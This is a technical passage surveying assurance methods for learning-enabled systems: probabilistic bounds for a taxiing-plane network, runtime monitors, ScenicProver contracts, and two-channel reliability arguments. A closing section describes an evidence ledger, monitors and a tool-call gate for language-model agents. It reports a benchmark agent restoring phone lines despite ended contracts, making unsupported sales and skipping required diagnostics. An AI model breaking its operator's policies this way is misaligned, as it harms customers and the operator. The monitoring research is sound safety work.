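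$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Repeating this scenario once raises the error probabilities from 20 and 10 percent to 34 and 21 percent.

For TaxiNet and another system, a simulated race car, calculating the basic summaries took about 80 seconds and 6 minutes. Once they exist, an engineer can combine them in any order with almost no further work. The results for 40 steps assume that the plane has at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight:

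| Lighting | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half.

An operator often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case Watson and colleagues give a rule that covers every sequence of $k$ scenarios drawn from $C_1, \dots, C_m$:

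$$\frac{\{\varphi\}\,C_1\,\{\varphi\}\{\epsilon\} \quad \dots \quad \{\varphi\}\,C_m\,\{\varphi\}\{\epsilon\}}{\{\varphi\}\,(C_1 \mid \dots \mid C_m)^k\,\{\varphi\}\{1-(1-\epsilon)^k\}}$$

The condition $\varphi$ limits how likely the plane is to be in each state. The premises require that if $\varphi$ holds before a scenario, the error probability is at most $\epsilon$, and $\varphi$ holds again afterwards if no error occurs. The chance of completing each scenario without an error is then at least $1-\epsilon$, and the chance of completing all $k$ without an error is at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$.

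For an unknown mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they proved the rule's premises with $\epsilon = 0.306$. The resulting bound is 52 percent after two scenarios and 97 percent after ten, when it is almost uninformative. In bright light only, $\epsilon$ can be 0.01, and the bound after ten scenarios is 9.6 percent. An operator could therefore justify use on well-lit taxiways much more easily than unrestricted use. Similarly, the race car never fails on straight segments in the model, but $\epsilon$ rises to 0.13 when the track can include right turns, and to 0.74 when it can also include left turns.

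Watson and colleagues warn that their models are highly simplified and that readers should not take the error probabilities at face value. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the figures themselves.

### Errors that come in runs

Both TaxiNet studies assume that the chance of a wrong estimate depends only on the plane's current state and, in the later study, the lighting. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a vehicle survives any single misreading but crashes after two in a row. Its network misreads 5 percent of images, and a mission has 100 readings.

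If the errors are independent, let $a_n$ be the probability of completing $n$ readings without a crash. The vehicle either starts with a correct reading, or with a misreading followed by a correct one, so

$$a_n = 0.95\,a_{n-1} + 0.05 \times 0.95\,a_{n-2}, \qquad a_0 = a_1 = 1$$

This gives $a_{100} \approx 0.79$, so the vehicle crashes in about 21 percent of missions.

Now suppose that a misreading has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, perhaps because the same shadow is still in view. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent, a misreading must follow a correct reading with probability $0.05 \times 0.5 / 0.95 \approx 0.026$. Let $c_n$ and $m_n$ be the probabilities that the vehicle has survived $n$ readings and the last was correct or a misreading. Then

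$$c_{n+1} = 0.974\,c_n + 0.5\,m_n, \qquad m_{n+1} = 0.026\,c_n, \qquad c_1 = 0.95,\; m_1 = 0.05$$

After 100 readings, $c_{100} + m_{100} \approx 0.27$. The vehicle now crashes in about 73 percent of missions, although its confusion matrix is the same.

| Chance that a misreading repeats | Missions with a crash |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 21% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 100% (all readings wrong or none) | 5% |

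A stronger tendency for misreadings to repeat does not always make a crash more likely, because the same number of misreadings eventually falls into fewer, longer runs. The error rate alone does not determine how often the vehicle crashes. With five misreadings in every mission, it would never crash if no two were adjacent, and it would crash every time if two of them always were.

A chain built from the confusion matrix would give 21 percent in every row of the table. To get the right answer, engineers would have to include in the state whether the last reading was wrong. They would also have to estimate the new probabilities from recorded sequences of images, because unrelated test images do not contain this information. Separate matrices for bright and dark images remove the dependence caused by lighting, but not the dependence caused by a dirty lens or a worn stretch of centre line.

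### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

Engineers can also leave the network out of the analysis and ask what the rest of the system needs from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) does this for TaxiNet's controller and the plane's dynamics. The method takes a finite model of these two parts and a safety property, and produces the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe and forbids all others. For the small vehicle above, this assumption is "no two misreadings in a row".

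The calculation starts with a check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. If it is not, the controller needs fixing first. The method then has four steps:

1. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and find the ways in which the system can reach an error.
2. Work backwards from each error, and mark every state from which the system can reach it before the network gives another estimate. The network can no longer prevent the error there.
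3. Group together the states that look the same to someone who sees only the chosen signals. If one state in a group is unsafe, treat the whole group as unsafe.
4. Remove the unsafe groups. The machine that remains accepts exactly the safe sequences.

If the chosen signals include the plane's true state, the result gives a requirement for each situation. For example, with three classes of position, when the plane is on the right of the taxiway and heading right, the network may report any of these:

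- on the centre line, heading right;
- on the right, heading straight;
- on the right, heading right.

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, as the plane needs to. If errors in position and heading are independent, the probabilities in the paper imply that TaxiNet gets both right in about 31 percent of such cases and gives an acceptable estimate in about 74 percent. When the plane is on the centre line and heading straight, every estimate is acceptable because no single turn from there causes an error.

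A network that meets all these requirements satisfies the weakest assumption, so the system is safe. Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets them for every image, but developers can test it against the requirements using ordinary labelled images, or use the requirements in training. Boeing is using them to help work out requirements for the network.

### A monitor that sees only estimates

The plane's true state isn't available during operation, so the team also calculated an assumption that refers only to the estimates, intended as a runtime monitor. With three classes of position, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and dynamics. With 101 classes, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to calculate.

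This monitor can guarantee safety without checking whether any estimate is right because the model is completely predictable. The plane starts on the centre line, the estimates determine the controller's commands, and the commands determine where the plane goes. The monitor therefore tracks the plane's position from the commands alone, and stops the plane when the next command would cause an error. If a gust of wind or a wet surface moves the real plane, the monitor's tracked position will be wrong and the guarantee will no longer hold.

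PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never reaches an error. But the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The printed probabilities imply that the monitor has intervened by the second estimate in about 8 percent of journeys, and by the tenth in about half. An operator would need to show that stopping is safe, and even then a plane that stops on half its journeys is of little use.

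An estimates-only monitor fails completely for the Jackal's dial network, because nothing in the rover's commands predicts the radiation at the next waypoint and any report of "green" might be false. The only safe sequences would be those in which the network reports orange or red at the first waypoint and the rover leaves. A monitor that refers to the true level is more useful for testing, and forbids only a report of "green" when the dial shows a dangerous level.

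### Choosing between the methods

| | Lemma about the network | Table of measured errors | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Universal claim about the system model | Estimated probability of an error | Exact requirement on the network, or a monitor |
| Main assumptions | The solver and compiler are correct; the model of the world is accurate | Images in use resemble the test images; errors depend only on the modelled state and condition | The models of the controller and dynamics are accurate; for a system guarantee, the network meets the requirement or the monitor can stop the system safely |
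| Networks that take images | Rarely, because the property is hard to write | Yes | Yes |
| After retraining | Run the solver again | Measure the errors again | Keep the requirement and repeat the tests |

For a small network with numerical inputs, a lemma gives the strongest result, and the proof about the rest of the system still holds after retraining as long as the new network has the same property. For a network that takes images, it makes sense to calculate the weakest assumption first, because this shows which errors matter and lets developers focus their test images on them.

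Tools such as ScenicProver can combine failure rates from tests of the neural network with proofs about the other components, but they cannot recover information about consecutive errors if the tests did not record it.

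## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into one probability bound

The Jackal's operator might have a proof about one node, test results for another and a manufacturer's accuracy figure for a third. To approve the rover, a regulator needs a claim about whole missions, such as "at most 1 percent of missions fail". An engineer can derive such a claim from mixed evidence, even without knowing whether the nodes tend to fail together.

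### Adding up failure rates and doubts

Suppose someone has shown that a mission succeeds whenever every node meets its contract. A mission can then fail only if at least one node breaks its contract. With $F_k$ for the event that node $k$ does so during a mission,

$$P(\text{mission fails}) \;\leq\; P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;\leq\; P(F_1) + \dots + P(F_n)$$

The last step is to apply the union bound. The probability that at least one node breaks its contract during a mission is at most the sum of the individual nodes' probabilities of doing so. The sum may be too high, because it counts a mission twice if two nodes break their contracts, but it is never too low, however strongly the failures depend on each other.

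Nobody knows the true failure rates. The evidence about node $k$ gives an upper limit $f_k$, with a probability of at most $\delta_k$ that the limit is wrong. By the same reasoning, the probability that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of the $\delta_k$. The result for the whole rover is

$$P(\text{mission fails}) \;\leq\; \sum_k f_k \quad \text{with confidence at least } 1 - \sum_k \delta_k$$

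Here is an example with invented figures for three of the Jackal's nodes:

| Node | Evidence | Missions with a failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A proof | None | 100% |
| Navigation | 1,000 random simulated missions without a failure | At most 0.46% | 99% |
| Localisation | The manufacturer's figure, taken on trust | At most 0.5% | 99% |
| All three | Union bound | At most 0.96% | 98% |

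Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. To get a single number, an engineer can account for the remaining 2 percent of doubt with the worst-case assumption that every mission fails if a limit is wrong. The probability of failure is then at most $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0096 \approx 2.9$ percent, about two thirds of which comes from doubt about the evidence.

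The failure rates must refer to the same missions. If the manufacturer measured accuracy in an open field, the 0.5 percent does not apply in a store full of metal tanks, and the sum is meaningless. The units must match too, so an engineer has to convert a network's error rate per image into a rate per mission before adding it.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of tested components grows. If each has passed 1,000 tests, with 99 percent confidence in each limit, the totals are:

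| Tested components | Missions with a failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.5% | 99% |
| 3 | At most 1.4% | 97% |
| 10 | At most 4.6% | 90% |
| 30 | At most 14% | 70% |
| 100 | At most 46% | None |

Testing the parts can therefore take more runs than testing the whole. To claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of missions fail, a team needs 299 full missions without a failure. If the team instead tests ten components separately, and divides both the 1 percent failure limit and the 5 percent chance of error equally among them, each component needs 5,296 tests without a failure. Separate testing makes sense if component tests are much cheaper, the team can reuse old results, or proofs cover much of the system.

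### How ScenicProver combines evidence

*ScenicProver* describes a tool of the same name that extends the contract approach used for the rovers to systems with learned parts. The tool builds on Scenic, a language for writing programs that generate random scenes, such as a road with varying weather and traffic. A simulator then plays out each scene.

In ScenicProver, the engineer divides the system into components and lists what each receives from other components, what it senses, what it outputs and what it does in the world. A component can contain smaller ones, and its code can be anything that runs in the simulator, including a neural network. Contracts use a temporal logic for finite runs. They can require a condition to hold "always", such as "the car never comes within 5 metres of the one ahead", whereas the rules of Luckcuck and colleagues can only be used to derive that a guarantee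 holds "eventually".

Each contract has a probability, which is the share of simulated runs that satisfy it. A run with twenty misreadings in a row counts as one failure, just like a run with a single misreading, so the bound remains valid when errors come in bursts. Three kinds of evidence can support a contract:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates a fixed number of random runs and calculates a lower bound on the success rate at a chosen confidence.
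- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for the theorem prover Lean 4. If Lean accepts it, the contract has probability 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence, which the tool accepts.

Rules then determine the probability of each combined contract from the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of its parts:

| Operator | What it does | Resulting lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Replaces a contract with one that it implies | Unchanged |
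| Composition | Joins the contracts of connected components | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
| Conjunction | Combines two contracts of one component without losing information | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
| Strong merge | Gives both guarantees when both assumptions hold | $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ |
| Weak merge | Gives at least one guarantee when either assumption holds | A weighted average |

The expression $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ is the union bound written in terms of success probabilities. ScenicProver combines confidences by multiplying them, which assumes that all evidence is independent. This assumption fails if an engineer uses the same simulated runs for two contracts. Adding the doubts (one minus each confidence) and subtracting the sum from one would avoid the assumption and barely lower the combined confidence. Two confidences of 99.9 percent give 99.8 percent this way, compared with 99.8001 percent by multiplication.

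Other researchers had already developed theories of probabilistic contracts, but ScenicProver also produces the evidence and calculates the bounds. The tool Pacti works out most of the combined contracts. If Pacti cannot show that one contract implies another, the user can supply a Lean proof.

The rules require both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs, which limits how much test evidence a team can reuse. If developers replace the car's controller, the new driving behavior changes what the sensors detect, so the old test results for perception may no longer apply. The proofs remain valid because they cover every run.

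Contracts also have to be read with their assumptions, because a run that violates a contract's assumption counts as satisfying the contract. If a contract covers only dry weather and it rains in 99 percent of runs, the system satisfies the contract with a probability of at least 99 percent, even if it always fails in dry weather.

### Proving one part of the conditions and testing the rest

Weak merge is new in ScenicProver and accounts for most of its advantage. Suppose one contract covers good conditions, with assumption $A_1$, and another covers the rest. The combined contract has probability

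$$p_1 \, P(A_1) + p_2 \, (1 - P(A_1))$$

If the team has proved the first contract, $p_1$ is 1. In practice, the tool generates random scenes, counts each one that satisfies $A_1$ as a success, and simulates only the rest. This works only if the tool can determine from the start of a scene whether it satisfies $A_1$.

The combined contract ensures only that one of the two guarantees holds. This is as strong as either guarantee alone if the two are the same, as they are for the emergency-braking system in the first case study. The system estimates the distance to the car ahead as the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser has the same guarantee when there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

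If two of three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the third reading is. The team could therefore prove that perception is accurate when both guarantees apply, without any evidence about the camera. Both guarantees applied in 35 percent of scenes. The formula for the median in the printed assurance case repeats one pair of inputs and omits another, so it does not compute a median. The conclusion still follows unless the camera is the second input, in which case the formula returns a camera reading that is too high.

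The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and a camera system that tracks the ground. Proofs and assumptions cover the 53 percent of scenes with good satellite reception and moderate wind.

| After 8 hours of simulation | Emergency braking | Drone |
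|---|---|---|
| Success rate with proofs and tests | At least 94.59% | At least 99.81% |
| Success rate for the baseline | At least 91.55% | At least 99.61% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Time to beat the baseline's 8-hour result | 15 minutes | At most 4 hours |

For the drone, the baseline is a test of the whole system, which completed 1,752 runs without a failure. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes because of the proof. This halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent.

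The braking comparison is less clear. The paper describes the baseline as testing the whole system, but the printed case shows that these runs tested only perception. In 220 of the 3,594 runs that counted, the distance estimate was off by more than 0.1 metres at some point. The analysis treats each of these as a possible failure to keep the distance, although many of the errors would be harmless. A test that recorded whether the car came within 5 metres might have given a result well above 91.55 percent, and perhaps above 94.59 percent.

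### What the two results take on trust

In both case studies, the analysis assumes that the sensor guarantees always hold under the stated conditions. For the drone, it also assumes that a contract about how accurately the aircraft follows commands always holds. If each of these three contracts failed in 0.13 percent of the runs to which it applies, the union bound would add about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, enough to eliminate the advantage over whole-system testing.

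For the car, the team assumed that the brakes perform as specified in at least 99 percent of runs. This assumption accounts for one percentage point of the possible failures in both braking results. The claim also assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, about 19 km/h, and that the car ahead never brakes harder than the car behind can. It therefore does not cover a collision with a car that has just hit a wall.

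Neither study used a real camera network. The braking simulation instead added a little random noise to the true distance, whatever the weather. A real network might fail in heavy rain, when the laser is also unreliable, and two wrong readings can make the median wrong. The results of the tests outside the guaranteed conditions are therefore probably too favourable.

All the test results apply to the simulated system. The ScenicProver paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work. An engineer could add an assumption about this difference, with its own probability, but would need trials with real vehicles to justify the number.

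ScenicProver prints the complete argument as indented text. Each entry gives a component, its contract, the probability and confidence, and the evidence, which can be a proof, a number of test runs or the word "Assumed". A reviewer who doubts the radar guarantee can see which results depend on it.

The team spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Using an AI model does not weaken the evidence, because ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof. People still have to check that the contract expresses what they want.

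### Doubt about a proof

ScenicProver assigns an accepted proof a probability of 1, but the side claims about a proof can still be false. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to account for such doubts. In that paper, a component is perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Its probability of imperfection is an assessor's degree of belief that it has at least one critical fault.

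A proof reduces this probability but does not make it zero. The size of the reduction depends on whether the specification captures the real safety requirement, how much of the component the proof covers, and how reliable the tools are. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, although they admit that nobody has experience assessing them.

In the Jackal example, suppose an assessor has 1 percent doubt about the Agent's proof. This doubt lowers the overall confidence from 98 to 97 percent but leaves the failure rate unchanged, because a flawed proof is flawed for every mission. The single worst-case number rises from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The calculation treats every confidence, including those from tests, as a degree of belief.

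### A learned component with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby developed their idea for systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where a complex computer system and a simple hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor. The complex system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.

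If two complex channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, it is wrong to multiply the rates to get 1 in a million, because some situations are harder than others, and a situation that causes one channel to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail. The calculation changes if channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. Let $p_A$ be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

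B's perfection is a fact about the whole channel, and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore reveals nothing more about whether B is perfect, and the probabilities can be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \;\leq\; p_A \times p_B$$

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may depend on each other. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults that affect both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is such a fault:

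$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \;\leq\; C + (1 - C) \, P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' average estimates, excluding the shared faults. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$ lowers it only to about 1 in 100,000, because $C$ then accounts for nearly all of it.

Littlewood and Povyakalo give a method that does not require the assessor's beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ to be independent. It multiplies the two claimed probabilities and adds the doubts, which the union bound justifies. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 percent confident that $p_B$ is too, they can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

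This design suits learned components because the backup can make up for a mediocre network. Suppose the Jackal's dial network misses 1 percent of dangerous readings. The operator adds a simple radiation alarm that sends the rover to the exit, and puts the probability that the alarm is imperfect at 1 percent. With $C = 10^{-4}$, the probability of missing a dangerous reading falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. If the alarm used the same camera as the network, a dirty lens could disable both, and $C$ would have to be much larger. The alarm may also end some missions unnecessarily, a risk that Littlewood and Rushby calculate separately.

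An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a shared fault can defeat a backup. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system judged healthier could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer discarded its warning unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the safety of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank, because the requirements for individual components may be wrong.

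### Two arguments for the same claim

The union bound applies to different claims that must all be true. When tests and a proof support the *same* claim, an engineer would expect the second piece of evidence to reduce doubt. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses separate formulas for these two situations, and it distinguishes between independent and dependent sources of evidence about one claim.

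*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a two-legged argument for the claim that a system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The first leg is a long series of tests without a failure, in which an oracle (a program or person) decides whether each result is correct. The second is a proof that the system meets its specification. Developers usually base the oracle on the specification, so an error in the specification can undermine both legs.

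In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each of the argument's two legs alone leaves 12 percent doubt about the claim. If the legs were independent, the combined doubt would be 1.4 percent. Accounting for the doubts the legs share raises it to 4.5 percent. The second leg is still worthwhile, but it reduces doubt less than it would if the legs were independent.

In another example, adding a successful proof makes the assessor less confident:

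| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests only | 99.96% |
| Proof and tests | 96.7% |

The assessor starts out almost sure that the specification is correct, with only 0.034 percent doubt. They also think that even with a correct specification, only about 1 percent of systems are perfect. Nearly every imperfect system would fail the proof if the specification is correct, and the model cautiously assumes that every system passes if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore has a probability of about 0.85 percent with a correct specification and 100 percent with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the doubt about the specification after a successful proof is

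$$\frac{0.00034 \times 1}{0.00034 \times 1 + 0.99966 \times 0.0085} \approx 3.8\%$$

If the specification is wrong, the test oracle is probably wrong too, so the tests also become less convincing. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these starting beliefs may be unrealistic, and leave open whether the effect occurs with real experts. They use the effect to warn more generally that even a small model can behave in ways its users would not notice from the final number.

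On the Jackal, testers and provers share the contract as their specification. A tester and a prover who both relied on the faulty English summary of the Radiation Sensor's contract would make the same mistake. An independent review of the contract could therefore be more useful than additional tests.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

These calculations combine failure rates from tests with personal judgements, and researchers disagree about whether the judgements should be expressed as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate both sides with historical decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were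 too low.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the judgements. For three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent, Bloomfield and Rushby show the following results:

| Relationship between the claims | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold; dependence unknown (union bound) | 55% |
| All must hold; independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible concerns | 85% |
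| Each addresses the same concerns in an independent way | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the union bound for general use, because the confidence it gives falls with every level of the argument. In an AI safety case from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the three supporting claims had confidences of 48, 81 and 56 percent. The union bound gives zero for the parent claim, while multiplying the figures gives 22 percent. They regard the product as correct here, because each figure already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

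Their averaging formula, which they suggest for arguments over the components of a system, can overstate confidence. If three nodes have a confidence of 99 percent and the fourth has 90 percent, the average is nearly 97 percent. But if the rover needs all four nodes, confidence in the rover cannot exceed 90 percent.

A NASA review of twelve methods for calculating confidence found that each could produce implausible results. In one method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.01 percent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject such an argument before calculating anything, because their method first requires every supporting claim to be convincing on its own. They use numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

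*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, some of whom doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to single numbers. The work involved is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many decisions a method requires of its users as the argument grows.

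Some methods express confidence in words or counts instead of probabilities. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors describe their confidence in deliberately vague terms and provides rules for combining these terms that a reader can inspect. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts resolved defeaters, where "7|9" means that the developers have dealt with seven of nine recorded doubts. This count is not a probability and gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, so an assessor still has to read the two that remain.

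For the Jackal, the best-supported numbers come from random runs, because another team can repeat them and check the result. A figure of 99 percent for trust in a manufacturer is not based on repeatable runs. An assessor who considers it arbitrary can leave it out of the sum and claim instead that, if Localisation meets its contract, at most 0.46 percent of missions fail, at 99 percent confidence. The regulator then has to decide separately whether to accept that Localisation meets its contract.

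## Evidence about agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task or conversation and decides which tools to use, for example to look up an account or restart a phone line. It has no beliefs that a model checker can inspect, and the same would be true of the Jackal's Agent if a neural network replaced it. Engineers mostly have recordings of the agent's runs and several programs that search them for different kinds of fault.

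*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger for combining the results of these programs. For each requirement, an assessor records what the evidence establishes and for which system.

### The evidence ledger

A run is a recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Huang writes each requirement as a formula over runs, in a temporal logic like the ones used for the rovers, with additional formulas about whether the recorded facts still support an action. Each check decides one formula and produces one of four types of claim:

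- Exact: the formula holds in every run of the system, under stated assumptions.
- On a named test suite: a count of the recorded runs that exercised the requirement and of those that violated it.
- Risk bound: a limit on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs.
- Descriptive: a figure such as the share of failures that a monitor caught, with no claim about other runs.

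An obligation consists of a requirement, the system it applies to, and the type of claim the assessor needs. Huang counts an obligation as established if the evidence supplies that claim. It is addressed but not established if a check in use could decide the formula but the evidence does not supply the claim, and unaddressed if no check in use could decide the formula.

The ledger's definition of a system includes the model and its settings, the prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, including the users. Changing any of these creates a new system, and results from the old one do not count for it without a further argument. In GSN, by contrast, the author decides how far each piece of evidence applies. An author could still draw the case in GSN, citing the established entries as solutions and showing every other obligation as an unsupported goal.

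### Four checks on 456 runs

Huang tried the ledger on recordings from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a phone company. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times, for a total of 456 runs. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Current models are much more capable, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in use now, but the method of accounting does not depend on the model.

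The benchmark has its own outcome check, which tests whether the agent reached the expected result. Huang added three more checks, one at a time:

| Check | Runs it flags | Runs flagged by any check so far | Runs that only this check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Warning monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The rule checker compares each complete run with 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. One rule limits a data top-up to 2 GB, and another requires the agent to run a diagnostic after each repair. A second checker, written separately but based on the same rule texts, gave the same verdict for every rule on every run. This agreement is evidence against coding errors, but both programs rely on the same reading of the rules, so it would not reveal a misreading.

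The support check tests whether an action contradicts the agent's information. In one run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 GB of a 15 GB allowance and told the customer that this was within the limit. It later read the same figure, said there was plenty left, and sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars. This broke no rule, because the agent had checked the usage and the price and kept the top-up below 2 GB. But the only reason to sell a top-up is that the data has run out, and the agent had twice read figures showing that it had not.

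In Huang's logic, an action has support if the argument for it, and everything that argument rests on, still stands after later corrections. The structure of these arguments comes from the recorded text, so a verdict concerns what the agent had read and written, not what happened inside the model. Extracting that structure from a conversation can introduce errors, so Huang's experiment used two simple tests instead. The first required the agent to have run a diagnostic after its last change, with a healthy result, before claiming to have fixed a fault. The second required it to have read that the allowance was exhausted before selling a top-up. 112 runs failed the first test and five failed the second. Of these 117 runs, 71 had passed the outcome check.

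The warning monitor is a classifier trained on the outcome check's verdicts to predict from the start of a run whether the run will fail. The ROS monitors instead compare messages with a formal property. In one run, where a messaging fault had six causes, the warning monitor raised an alarm at step 4. The agent took 107 steps without an unsupported action and still failed.

The six additional runs that the monitor flagged reached the right outcome, broke none of the rules that counted and passed the support check. They are false alarms by the standard the monitor learned from, so the rise from 401 to 407 is not evidence of six more failures.

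Four rules account for 307 of the 540 rule violations, and the checker applies those four using information about the fault that the agent never received. Some of these violations may reflect what the agent could not have known, although a customer's description often gives good clues about the fault.

At least 45 of the 49 runs that no check flagged still broke a formatting rule, which forbids putting text and a tool call in the same message. Huang left this rule out of the count because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. Other faults might be outside the scope of every check. Huang gives the example of someone who misleads an agent with a selection of true facts. None of the four checks would flag this, because each fact is correct and the agent's reasoning from them may be sound. To catch it, someone would first have to write a requirement about where facts come from and what the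 sender left out.

Some requirements cannot be decided from one run. An assessor has to compare runs to find out whether an agent treats the same request consistently, or whether an irrelevant detail such as a customer's name changes its decision. Huang's logic does not cover such comparisons yet.

### The ended-contract rule

One of the 20 rules concerns customers' phone contracts. Once the agent has seen a record showing that the contract for a line has ended, it must not restore that line:

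$$\Box\,\forall \ell \cdot \big(\textit{ended}(\ell) \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg\textit{restore}(\ell)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a phone line, *ended* means that a record returned to the agent shows an ended contract, and *restore* means that the system carries out the agent's call to restore the line.

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored the line despite the ended contract, then transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark required only the transfer, so it scored the run as a complete success.

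The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them. The outcome check passed 22 of these. The 30 violations are 6.6 percent of all 456 runs, but 94 percent of the runs in which the rule applied. An assurance case that gave only the first figure could make the violations look like occasional lapses.

A gate can prevent these violations. A gate is a program that receives each tool call before the system executes it and can refuse the call. The rule as written refers to the future, which a gate cannot see, but an equivalent version refers only to the past:

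$$\Box\,\forall \ell \cdot \big(\textit{restore}(\ell) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{O}\,\textit{ended}(\ell)\big)$$

**O** means "now or at some earlier point". Whenever the agent asks to restore a line, the gate searches the records the agent has received so far and refuses if any of them shows an ended contract. The rule therefore holds in every run of the system with the gate, however the language model behaves, provided that every restoration call goes through the gate, the gate keeps the whole history, and nothing changes between the check and the execution. When Huang replayed the 30 recorded calls through such a gate, it refused all of them.

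The guarantee covers only recorded contracts. If the agent never looks up the line, no record shows an ended contract and the gate allows the call. Another of the 20 rules requires the agent to read the record first, and the agent followed it in all 83 runs where it applied. An engineer could have the gate enforce that rule too. Neither rule would protect against an outdated record, because no check can access the true state of the contract.

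Gates also cannot make an agent take an action. In 23 of the 435 runs that required a diagnostic after a repair, the agent did not run one, and refusing its calls would not have made it do so.

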